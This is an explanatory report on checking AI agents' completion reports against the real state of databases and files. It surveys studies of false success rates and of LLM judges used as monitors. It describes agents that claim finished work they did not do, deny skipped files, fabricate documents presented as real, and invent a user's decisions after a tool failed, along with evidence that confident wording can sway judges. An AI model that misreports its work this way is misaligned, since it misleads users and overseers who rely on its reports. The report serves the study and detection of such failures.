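# Checking AI agents' completion reports against the state of their environment

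## What does it mean to check an agent's report against its environment?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. A tool is outside software, such as the interface to a booking system or a program that edits files. The model writes a request (a tool call), the software handles it and sends back a message (a tool response), and the model reads that message before choosing its next step. At the end, the model writes a completion report, which states what it did and whether the task is finished. A person who has handed work to an agent often reads little else.

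The run also leaves a transcript, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool responses. The environment state is separate from all of these and consists of the actual contents of the databases, files and services that the agent acts on. An effect is a change that a tool call makes to this state. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, illustrates the difference between transcript and outcome with a flight booking. An agent might end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends only on whether the database holds a reservation.

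Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, which describes a benchmark of business tasks, opens with a traveller asking a support agent for a quiet room, away from elevators and ice machines. The agent collects the booking reference, looks up the reservation and says it has added the request. But the list in the booking's `special_requests` field is still empty, as the traveller finds out at check-in. In this case, checking the report against the environment means opening the booking and looking at that field.

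*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this mismatch false success. One of its examples is an airline agent that confirms a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. After a crash or a refusal, the customer would at least know that the refund was still unresolved.

Most completion reports contain several claims, or checkable statements. The quiet-room task, for example, also starts with an open support ticket that the agent has to resolve. If the agent reports "I have added your preference and closed the ticket", it is making two claims, and one can be true while the other is false.

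### Three accounts of one action

For any single action, there is the agent's report of it, the tool response, and the change in the environment's state. The agent cannot observe that change directly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal model of the ThinkingBox tasks in which the agent acts only on the history of messages and tool responses. The agent can call a tool to read back a booking, for example, but the result is another tool response.

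*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) represents a tool call as a tuple (a, r, S, S′), where a is the action, r is the response, and S and S′ are the states of the world before and after. The paper defines a tool as atomic if r faithfully encodes the change from S to S′. Much real software is not atomic, because the acknowledgment reaches the agent by one path (the response channel) and the action changes the world by another (the effect channel).

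The agent's report can contradict the tool response. Suppose the agent tries to modify the booking, receives an error, and tells the traveller that the preference is in place. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) isolates this situation by fixing a failed tool response in advance and checking the model's final claims against what the model had observed. The agent may also report an update it never attempted. Microsoft's wording (the agent "confirmed work it never did") suggests this happened with the quiet room. A claim is an overclaim if the agent's own transcript contradicts it.

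The tool response can differ from the state. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, found an example in MedAgentBench, a benchmark with a simulated health-record system. When an agent sends a request to write to a patient's record, the benchmark checks that the data parses and returns "POST request accepted and executed successfully" without changing any record. The designers documented this deliberate simplification in their paper, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. A defect in another benchmark, AgentDojo, is more like the hotel example. Its car-rental tool leaves the end time out of the saved reservation but includes it in the confirmation. A hotel booking tool with the same fault would confirm the quiet room and leave the list empty.

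Errors run in the other direction too. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built a set of simulated services with network faults. In some episodes a request times out although the service carried it out, and in others a success message follows a request that the service carried out twice. *RetryBench*, a study of when agents should retry, lists what a timeout can mean: *RetryBench* (2026) has the call failing before execution, still running, or finished but not yet visible to a later read. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, reduces the problem to one line,

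O(s_commit) = O(s_no-commit),

where O is what the agent observes, s_commit is the state in which the write happened and s_no-commit the state in which it did not. If the two observations are identical, a cleverer model cannot tell the states apart by thinking harder about the message.

Finally, a report can match the tool's response and still be wrong about the state of the environment. With the faulty booking tool, the agent passes on a confirmation it did receive. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) wanted to rule out such echoing when they tested agents in simulated houses. Their agents see only camera images and get no signal that an action worked, but must still end with a report, so a correct report has to rest on what the agent saw.

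### Four combinations of report and fact

If one sets the tool response aside and compares the report with the state, a single claim has four possible outcomes.

| | The preference is in the booking | The list is still empty |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent reports it done** | True success | False success |
| **The agent reports it not done** | False report of failure | Honest failure |

False reports of failure get the least attention. In the hotel case, the update goes through but the response gets lost, and the agent apologises that it could not add the preference. The traveller tries again and the booking lists the preference twice, which is harmless. The same sequence with a card payment produces a second charge. A monitor that examines only claims of success will miss these false reports.

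All four occur in practice. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents control a simulated two-armed robot and then declare whether they had succeeded. In 75 attempts, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced 54 true successes, 14 honest failures, 3 false successes and 1 false report of failure. Lyu and colleagues call the last two "overclaim" and "underclaim". By "overclaim" they mean a claim that contradicts the state of the world, whatever the transcript contains. In the remaining 3 attempts, the agent hit a resource limit before declaring anything. They count such runs separately because a forced stop leaves the agent's judgment unobserved. Chen and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent turns on the lamp as asked but does not recognise that the task is complete and keeps navigating.

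A report can also state uncertainty. Li's services let an agent list the operations whose outcome it does not know. After a timeout, the most accurate report may be "I sent the request but could not confirm it", which fits none of the four cells. Some of Li's timed-out requests take effect 90 seconds after the agent sent them, so a correct report of failure could become false a minute later.

Honest failure is sometimes the correct result of a task. In Wang's example, an agent told to "update only if the record has not changed" should stop if it finds that the record has changed. His framework therefore scores whether the agent reached the requested state separately from whether it followed the task's policy. The four labels describe the accuracy of the report, not whether the agent should have changed the booking.

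### Why intent does not enter into it

Suppose the agent reported success but the list is empty. The agent may have had information that no update took place and reported success anyway, which most people would call a lie. It may have misread an error or lost track of a step in a long conversation. Or the booking tool may have returned a confirmation without saving anything. In each case the record looks the same, and the traveller still spends the night next to the ice machine.

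The check compares the agent's claim with the state of the environment and does not examine the agent's beliefs. Chen and colleagues establish whether the agent reached the required state, whether it issued a judgment, and whether that judgment matches the state. They say explicitly that they do not treat a failed report as identifying a cause inside the model.

A mismatch between an agent's report and its environment does not alone show what to repair. The tool's response can help locate the fault. An error followed by a claim of success points to the agent, while a confirmation when the record hasn't changed points to the tool. Telling a lie from a mistake takes a different kind of evidence, so even a high rate of false success reports does not by itself show that a model is deceptive.

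The check also doesn't show whether the agent had good grounds for its report. An agent that relays a false confirmation reports its evidence faithfully, so it would pass an audit like the one in *Failure-Transparent Agents* but fail a comparison with the database. An agent that gets a timeout and guesses that the update worked will sometimes be right, and the state check will then count its report as a true success. *RetryBench* addresses a similar problem with retries by replaying one decision across several hidden states that fit the same visible evidence, which exposes decisions that were right only by luck. The traveller cares about the state of the booking, but someone who wants to know whether an agent's habits are sound also needs this kind of test.

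### Postconditions, monitors and verdicts

A program can do the looking if someone first writes down what it should find. A postcondition is a condition on the environment state that must hold once an action or task is complete. Mansoor and colleagues define it as a function C(S′) that equals 1 if and only if the state after the action fully and correctly reflects all the expected effects. For the quiet room, Microsoft's own checks amount to

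C(S′) = [quiet-room request ∈ booking.special_requests] ∧ [ticket.status = "solved"] ∧ [ticket.resolution_action = "modification-completed"],

where ∈ means "is in the list" and ∧ means "and". A weaker condition, for instance that the list is not empty, would accept a request for a cot.

Mansoor and colleagues warn against checking only that some object exists, and note that no system can infer the full condition from the tool call alone. Their own example shows how easy it is to get the condition wrong. The task is to set a customer's status to ACTIVE and send exactly one welcome message, but their postcondition tests for the status "activate" and an activation time, and omits the message. Taken literally, it would reject a correct record and fail to detect a missing message.

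The program that evaluates such conditions is called a monitor, a term from runtime verification. This branch of computer science checks whether an actual run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. Leucker (2013) defines a monitor as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". A trace is the sequence of events or states so far. A monitor for completion reports is separate from the agent and can read the environment state as well as the trace. It should only read, as Mansoor and colleagues insist for their verifier, because a check with no side effects is safe to repeat.

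The monitor gives each claim a verdict of true, false or undecided. It needs "undecided" because it can't always see a write when it checks. Many databases and services offer only eventual consistency, a guarantee that reads will show the latest write in time, but not necessarily at once. In Li's simulated mail service, the folder of sent messages lags by 120 seconds. One of his social platforms has no way to list posts, so a monitor could never confirm a post there, however long it waited. A monitor limited to true and false would report a write it could not yet see as missing, and an agent acting on that verdict might do the work twice.

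Some requirements can't be checked against records. The agent in Microsoft's example should also tell the traveller that the preference is subject to availability, and the benchmark uses a second language model to read the reply and check whether it did. A correct entry in `special_requests` doesn't guarantee that the room will be quiet, either.

### How this differs from testing and from benchmarks

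Testing before release means running the agent on sample tasks. The results can justify putting the agent into service, but they don't show whether it changed this traveller's booking tonight. In *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, Leucker and Schallhart compare runtime verification, which checks the actual run, with testing and with model checking, which proves properties of a mathematical model of a system. In *Teaching Runtime Verification*, Leucker argues for checking the actual run because an implementation may behave slightly differently from its model. Language-model agents can also behave differently from one run to the next. When Microsoft gave each model 20 attempts at every task, models often completed a task on some attempts and failed it on others.

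Benchmark grading looks more like monitoring, since many graders inspect the state of the environment after the run. But some don't: MedAgentBench grades a write by whether the agent sent a correct request, without checking the patient record.

A grader that reads the state has advantages that a deployed monitor lacks. Microsoft says final-state evaluation works only if the benchmark controls the starting point and every way the state can change. Each quiet-room attempt begins with a fresh copy of the records, only the agent's tools can alter them, and the grader compares the result with a correct database prepared in advance. In a real hotel, a clerk might add the preference over the phone while the agent is still talking, and a false report would pass. Another clerk might delete it afterwards and make a true report look false. The monitor also has no prepared database, so it must work out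 what to check from the traveller's request and the agent's claims.

CodeActionBench never returns its verifier's result to the agent, because the benchmark measures the agent's own judgment of whether it has finished. But a monitor in service can act on what it finds. If it reads the booking a few seconds after the agent claims to be done, it can hold back the confirmation, return the task to the agent or alert a member of staff before the traveller reaches the hotel.

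## How often do agents report work they did not do?

Published estimates range from under 2% to more than 80%. Models differ, but much of the spread comes from how researchers define a false report and what total they divide by.

### Runs that a benchmark marks as failed

The largest count based on a known correct end state comes from Advani, who collected 9,876 public runs of tau2-bench. In this benchmark, agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and a program compares the final state of the environment with the correct one. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by matching the agent's closing message against two lists of text patterns, one for assertions of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set", and one for admissions and open questions, such as "I cannot" and "shall I proceed". A failed run counts as a false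 success if its message matches only the first list, an honest failure if it matches only the second, and ambiguous if it matches both or neither.

Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 were false successes, 753 were honest failures and 361 were ambiguous. False successes made up 36% of failed runs and 6% of all runs.

Human labels for 200 of the failed runs agreed with the patterns 91.5% of the time. That sample included no ambiguous runs, which make up a fifth of the failures, so it can't show how many of those were false successes. The patterns also don't check whether individual claims are true. If an agent cancels a booking, truthfully says so, and never issues the refund that the task also required, the run can count as a false success even though the sentence that triggered the label is true.

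False successes made up 45% of failures for the airline and 47% for the shop, but only 3% (15 runs) for the telephone company, where the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. Advani hypothesizes that an independent check may suppress false claims, which would be encouraging for anyone building a monitor. The evidence is only a correlation from a single domain, which may differ from the other two in ways unrelated to checking.

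The share of each model's failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Before its false successes, the Qwen model reasoned at length that the action should have worked but did not check whether it had. A higher share does not mean that a model fails more often.

A second set of runs, from AppWorld, avoids the problem with wording because the agents finish by writing a status of "success" or "fail" into a database. AppWorld is a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. Advani found 1,879 failed runs with a status, and in 1,425 of them (75.8%) the agent had written "success". The models date from around 2024 (GPT-4o and Llama 3 among them), so the figure may not hold for current ones. The analysis also keeps only the two agent designs that ever write "fail",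 and drops 1,042 of their runs that stopped without writing a status. Counting all of those as failed runs lowers the share to about 49%.

In a small test of browser agents, two models each attempted four tasks 20 times. Of the 160 runs, 91 ended with the agent falsely reporting success, and none ended with it admitting failure. When the tester introduced a more visible fault by wiping the login session halfway through, one of the models admitted the problem in 18 of 20 runs. Four tasks are far too few to estimate a general rate.

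Chen and colleagues' framework, VIGIL, scores doing a task separately from reporting it. For each of 1,000 episodes in simulated houses, W is 1 if the house ends up in the required state, and B is 1 only if W is 1 and the agent also ends the episode with a matching report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the required state about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes. But their B scores were 37.1% and 17.4%, because InternVL often finished a task and then kept moving around until its steps ran out.

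Other models reported success too readily. Claude Sonnet 4 ended 69.9% of all episodes with a report that the hidden state contradicted, GPT-5.4 54.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.6%. The difference between W and B does not show this. It was only 4.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4, because the model completed so little that it had few successes to misreport. For the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined closely, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress. These agents had only camera images to go on, so their error rates are probably higher than those of an agent that gets confirmations from a booking system.

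### Tasks that an agent cannot complete

Most benchmark failures are accidents. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, caused them on purpose, by writing 200 tasks with an obstacle in the way and giving them to 11 models from 2025 or earlier. Their definition of upward deception is an inequality,

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g),

where g is the user's goal, τ the full record of the run, R the final report, and Φ a function that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The inequality holds only if the task looks successful from the report and failed according to the record. Despite the name, it requires no intention to deceive.

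The agents faced ordinary obstacles. In one group of tasks, the researchers disabled the tools for reading files, and the agents gave an answer without mentioning the problem in 62.5% of cases, averaged over the models. They did the same in 76.4% of cases when the file opened but lacked the necessary information. In a third group, the requested file was unreadable and a file with a similar name was next to it. Agents answered from the wrong file, without saying so, in 53.6% of cases.

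The last two groups required an impossible download, either because the agent had no download tool or because the document did not exist. Some agents invented the document, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the real one. This happened in 22.3% of cases without a tool and 45.0% of cases without a document. The invented files included medical records and policy reports. For GPT-5, the rates were 5% and 0%. It often wrote a substitute file too, but labelled it as synthetic, which Guo and colleagues count as honest. However, it did not report the disabled file reader in 62.5% of cases.

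Some of these failures go unreported because of the instructions. Many tasks required a fixed format, such as a choice from several options, which leaves no obvious place to mention a broken tool. When Guo and colleagues removed that requirement for three of the models, the rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% in one model, from 95.0% to 72.5% in another and from 87.5% to 52.5% in the third. They also told the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual, which lowered the rates for the three models from between 64% and 83% to between 25% and 50%.

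### Tasks that are possible but long

In practice, an agent can usually open the files it is given, but it may not open all of them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, which tests this situation in five scenarios: a security audit of a billing service, a review of cloud infrastructure, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of mathematical proofs, and a plan drawn from a software team's backlog. Each scenario involves between 100 and 519 documents, whose combined text is short enough for the tested commercial models to take in at once. The researchers ran 12 models 20 times on each scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code scenarios, which left 1,140 runs.

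The measure of what an agent read is deliberately generous. For each file, the researchers list the lines that appear in no other file of the scenario. A file counts as touched if the agent, or a subagent to which it handed part of the work, received at least one of those lines in a tool response. One line in a search result is therefore enough, though the file's name alone is not. In 17.8% of the runs where every file was touched, the agent and its subagents had received less than half of the lines.

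Even so, the agent left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). A language model judge then compared the agent's final reply and saved report with the list of untouched files. In 409 of the incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, in 213 it did not mention the gap, and in 152 it admitted the gap. Smyth and colleagues call the first two outcomes misleading. Together they account for 80.4% of incomplete runs, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Only the 409 explicit claims are overclaims, meaning statements that the transcript contradicts. They make up 52.8% of incomplete runs and 35.9% of all runs.

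Agents missed more defects when they left files unread. The researchers had planted defects in every scenario, such as a backup job that reports success while failing. When agents falsely claimed a complete review, they missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% when they touched every file. When they admitted a gap, they missed 76.8%, but their users at least had a reason to look further.

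In a separate experiment with six models and 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in half of the runs and forbade them in the other half. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and agents reported 69.6% of the planted defects instead of 49.9%. Among the reviews that remained incomplete, however, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, so users were less likely to be warned when something was missing. The paper concludes that delegation doesn't make agents more honest, which is right for incomplete reviews. But there were fewer incomplete reviews with subagents (195 instead of 342), so the share of all runs that produced a misleading review fell from 46% to about 31%.

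These rates are probably near the upper end of what users encounter. Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to require thorough reading, and they say that simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour.

### Real coding sessions

Logs of real work give lower numbers that are harder to interpret. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents between September 2024 and April 2026, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by announcing a successful upload that the developer's next message contradicted. This percentage is a share of objections, not of sessions, and it excludes false reports that nobody noticed or that developers fixed themselves without comment.

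Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting grew as a share of these episodes. That need not mean more false reports, because the overall rate of episodes per user message was falling at the same time. Neither code-editor sessions nor command-line sessions showed a statistically significant rise when analyzed separately. Misreporting makes up a larger share of episodes in command-line sessions (26.66%, against 20.36% in code editors), and these sessions became more frequent late in the period, which may explain part of the trend.

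Finding false reports that nobody challenged requires checking a random sample. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that also supplied part of Tang's data. They compared the claims in each report with the preceding conversation and tool records. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported, and 57 had three or more such claims. The 37.24% figure is probably the best available estimate for everyday coding work, but it comes from developers who agreed to publish their logs, and it counts a report as unfaithful even if the faulty claim is a side remark.

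Agents rarely invent work from nothing. Yang and colleagues examined a separate set of 339 faulty claims that agents had admitted to when a user challenged them. Only 13 (3.8%) misstated whether or when an action took place or what it changed, while 69.3% overstated what real work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, and the pull request the user cared about tracked a branch in a contributor's copy. A monitor that confirmed only that a push had happened would have accepted the report.

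Clearing up after these claims took a median of three further messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of agent time. The means are higher (4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes) because a few cases took much longer.

Agents sometimes fabricate work outright. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the nonprofit AI research lab Transluce, describes an agent that was supposed to interview a user about product decisions. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up a choice for each one, wrote the choices into a file that other agents would treat as settled, and presented a summary of them as the user's decisions. The user replied that they were confused about where the answers had come from.

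Transluce found severe overselling of this kind in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from its own staff. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that people reported after delegating work to agents, and 10.3% of them (679 cases) were misrepresented actions. In one case, the agent left one of 15 files unchanged but reported changing it.

### Why the rates do not line up

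Yang and colleagues found a rate of 37% and Transluce found 1.8%, though both drew on the same collection of sessions. The figures can both be right because the two studies counted different things. Yang and colleagues took one report per session and counted any unsupported claim. Transluce counted only cases that were flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live, and had a second model argue against each severe verdict to remove false alarms. The other studies differ just as much in what they count.

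| Source | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, tau2-bench | Closing message asserts completion | Failed runs | 36% |
| Advani, AppWorld | Agent records "success" | Failed runs with a status | 75.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Final report contradicts the state | All episodes | 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Guo and colleagues | Answer with no mention of the disabled file reader | Tasks with that obstacle | 62.5% |
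| Smyth and colleagues | Gap in the review denied or unmentioned | Incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Tang and colleagues | Agent misreports its own work | Episodes with a developer's objection | 22.58% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | Sampled reports | 37.24% |
| Transluce | Severe overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |

The reported rate can change greatly with the denominator. Advani's 36% of failures is 6% of all runs, and the 80.4% in OverclaimBench is 55% of all runs. The studies also use different evidence. Advani's tau2-bench figure and VIGIL start from the state of the environment, while OverclaimBench and Yang's sample start from the agent's own records, so the same report could pass one test and fail the other. Results can also vary when the same test is repeated. In the browser experiments, a third model's false-success rate on a single login task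 varied between 10% and 60% from one session to the next.

The laboratories' own figures also depend on the test used. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model, a document that describes its tests. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company that reviewed the card for Claude Fable 5, the model wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. Yet in OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. The two tests set different tasks, and a model that summarises a coding session accurately may still overstate how many files it read.

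Progress on one kind of honesty also doesn't guarantee progress on another. In its card for the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. Smyth and colleagues quote a passage from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

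### Why agents report success

Researchers most often suggest that agents falsely report completion because training rewards appearing to finish a task. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader relies on the final message, a convincing false claim can score as high as completed work, and may score higher than an honest report of partial work.

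Smyth and colleagues distinguish two ways training could lead a model to report work it did not do. The grader may be unable to tell finished work from a good description of it, so the model learns to satisfy the grader. Or the training tasks may be so easy that the model always does the work it reports. The scores then never separate doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference appears only later, when a task is long enough that finishing it takes much more effort than claiming to have finished.

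Some evidence suggests that models learn to make false claims of success when training rewards the appearance of it. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 made false claims about its own actions, and Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI attributed this to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure. GPT-5, the model with this kind of training in Guo's experiments, was also the only one that never invented a file and passed it off as the real document when no such document existed. Yang and colleagues describe a model trained to imitate the responses of software tools. It learned to add assurances of success to those responses, which raised its scores from a judge model without making its predictions more accurate.

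The change in training seems to have had a narrow effect, though. Agents that have learned to admit that a task is impossible may still not admit that they skipped files. The GPT-5.6 models came out after the change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading.

Settling the cause would require training copies of one model with graders that differ only in whether they can see the work, then counting the false reports. None of these studies did this. Smyth and colleagues say that testing the cause was beyond their scope, and Tang and colleagues offer reward signals as one possible explanation. One of Advani's results also fits poorly with the second version, in which agents make false claims because finishing takes a lot of work. If that were right, hard tasks should produce more false claims, but in AppWorld, false successes made up 88.2% of failures on the easiest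 tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. This doesn't refute the idea, since the runs that fail an easy task may be unusual.

A rival explanation is that agents mostly make false reports because their tools don't clearly mark failed calls, not because they are hiding failures. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examines what agents do when a tool fails and the prompt does not tell them how to respond. Agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response explicitly marked the call as failed, and when it did, agents reported the failure honestly. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut dishonest answers by about a factor of ten.

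Missing error messages can't fully explain these false reports, because the disabled tools in Guo's experiments did return error messages and agents concealed the failures anyway. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents treat an error message as a minor glitch when it is a line of text with no instruction attached, so the form of the message may matter as much as its presence. In OverclaimBench, a false report didn't require a tool failure. The agent stopped reading and then described the review as complete.

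More feedback also doesn't always lead to better reports. Chen and colleagues gave their agents extra feedback after each action on whether an object was out of reach and whether the path was blocked. Claude Sonnet 4's false-report rate fell by 23 percentage points, but its B score rose by only 0.9 points, and more of its episodes ended with no report. GPT-5.4's false-report rate fell by just 3.6 points. The B score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which already tended to report accurately, rose by 13 points.

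Some false reports may come from careless reading rather than from a tendency to make work look finished. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a flawed mathematical proof and asked it to sign the proof off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form and said it had checked the argument line by line. The researchers suspect that it recognised a familiar proof and reconstructed it from memory. If they are right, rewarding agents for disclosing gaps would not be enough here, because the model may not have detected that it skipped the check.

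## Can a monitor tell from the transcript alone?

A monitor that reads only the transcript is easy to add because it doesn't need a password for the booking system or the payment service, and nobody has to write a postcondition first. The transcript contains all the evidence needed to check some claims, but no monitor, however careful, can check the others from the transcript alone.

### Which evidence settles which claim

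Reading a file leaves its contents unchanged, so a monitor can't check the claim "I read every file" against the state of the environment. It can check the claim against the transcript, because everything the agent read came through a tool response. Smyth and colleagues measured file coverage this way, but they needed the complete record, including the activity of subagents, which the command-line programs they tested store in different ways. A monitor that missed those records would wrongly flag an honest agent for skipping work.

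When an agent reports "I issued the refund", it is making a claim about an effect. If the transcript contains no call that could issue a refund, the claim is false and the monitor doesn't need to check further. A call followed by a confirmation supports the claim, but a tool can return a confirmation without making the change, so only the payment record can show whether the refund was issued.

| Claim | What the transcript contains | What settles the claim |
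|---|---|---|
| "I read all 100 files" | Text from only 60 of them | The transcript |
| "I issued the refund" | No call that could issue one | The transcript |
| "I issued the refund" | A refund call and a confirmation | The payment record |
| "I issued the refund" | A refund call and a timeout | The payment record |
| "I checked the proof line by line" | The text of the proof | Neither |

### Language models as judges

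The usual way to automate transcript reading is to have a second language model, called a judge, decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested this on 295 runs from the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench, split roughly evenly among false successes, true successes and honest failures. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

Each judge worked under five conditions. In three, it saw the whole run, the run without the agent's closing message, or only the user's requests and the tool records. In the other two, it saw the whole run with either a five-point checklist or an instruction to go through the run turn by turn. Three of the judges also received a version with the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken.

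Advani converted each judge's answer and stated confidence into a failure score, then measured AUROC, the chance that a random false success gets a higher failure score than a random true success. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best result was 0.640, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 judging runs without the closing message. GPT-4o, judging the whole run, scored 0.488. With about 100 runs of each kind, every AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.08, so many are indistinguishable from guessing.

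Adding the specification to the whole run seems to have helped a little. Sonnet's score rose from 0.576 to 0.632 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.529, while Llama's didn't change. Advani argues that the judges had the information and failed to use it, because Sonnet scored 0.640 without the specification, but the prompts that produced 0.632 and 0.640 also differ in whether they include the closing message. Still, 0.632 is a poor score for a judge that has a list of the expected actions.

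### Do judges follow the agent's wording?

Advani's explanation is that judges take confident language as evidence of completion. Judges gave honest failures higher failure scores than false successes in all 25 combinations of judge and condition. For three judges, Advani also compared messages that assert completion with messages that admit failure, and the scores differed by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some gap is reasonable, since an agent's admission is good evidence that it failed.

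To test the effect of wording alone, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of honest failures as confident announcements of success, leaving the tool records unchanged. GPT-4o and Sonnet, acting as judges, each changed its verdict in 11 of 45 cases. Removing the closing message also raised the AUROC of four of the five judges, though Llama's rose by only 0.004.

A larger randomised experiment with newer judges found no such effect. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) gave GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash code changes from 21 coding agents. The judges saw each change alone, with the agent's own final message, or with a message the same agent had written about a different problem. When the agent's own message was added, the share of failed code the judges accepted changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 percentage points, and none of these differences was distinguishable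 from zero.

These judges could examine the code itself, while Advani's had a conversation written mostly by the agent. Wording may matter most when a judge has little other evidence, but neither experiment tests that directly.

AppWorld agents write no closing message, so Advani gave three judges only each agent's sequence of calls, without the responses. The best AUROC was 0.537. According to Advani, the judges took long action sequences as a sign of completed work. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about wording, because on the easiest tasks, agents that falsely reported success made an average of 23 calls, while agents that admitted failure made 37. That difference should have pushed the scores the other way.

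A more basic problem is that the AppWorld test compared 100 false successes with 100 honest failures, so the agent had failed in all 200 runs. Asked whether the agent completed its task, a perfect judge would answer "no" every time and score exactly 0.5. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether judges can catch a false claim.

### Judges from late 2026

By late 2026, Advani's judges were all much less capable than the best models. Jiapeng Li tested four newer judges on 1,240 conversations from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. Li gave each judge the company's policy and the whole conversation, including tool calls and results, then compared its verdict with the final state of the database.

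GPT-5 mini accepted 57% of the failed conversations. GPT-6 Sol accepted only 7% of them, but it also rejected 79% of the successful ones. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, accepting 28% of the failed conversations and rejecting 25% of the successful ones. If failed and successful conversations count equally, Opus 5.5 was right just under three quarters of the time and GPT-6 Sol 57% of the time. These results look better than Advani's, but the failed conversations here include those in which the agent admitted failing, which are easier to recognise.

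Some of GPT-6 Sol's errors came from applying a stricter standard of success than the database comparison. The policy forbids an agent to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn, and one of the two agents did so in every conversation. The database comparison ignores this rule, but GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of that agent's successful conversations and cited the rule in nearly a third of them. A judge that assesses policy compliance can correctly identify a violation and still be wrong about whether the refund exists.

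Judges also found the failures of more capable agents harder to spot. Li had the three judges from the wording experiment assess code from 35 agents, showing them only the problem and the proposed change. For the median agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of changes that failed the project's tests, and the other two judges accepted about 66%. On the same problems, the judges accepted a larger share of failed changes from more capable agents (the rank correlation averaged 0.82). Eight configurations of a different coding agent showed the same pattern. The tests are sometimes wrong too, and a separate model disputed their verdict on 23% of a sample of failed changes that most judges had accepted. Even so, an error rate measured on today's agent may understate the rate for a more capable successor.

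Recent judges have done better on other tests. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) recorded people doing long tasks on a computer, then swapped the instructions between pairs of similar tasks so that half of the combinations no longer matched. In one mismatched recording, the person draws a pentagon instead of the triangle specified in the instruction, then recolours and exports it correctly. On the harder items, GPT-5.5, using tools to search the recording, rejected 90.0% of the mismatched recordings and accepted 71.8% of the valid ones, an average of 80.9%. It averaged 68.6% when it received everything at once. The open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B did worse with tools than without. None of the recordings contains a report from an agent, so the benchmark tests whether a judge can find a discrepancy but not whether it can resist a false claim.

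Judges seem to do best when they are told what to look for. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 graded agents' work against explicit criteria and disagreed with human graders on 3.6% of 941 decisions. Two runs of the judge disagreed almost as often.

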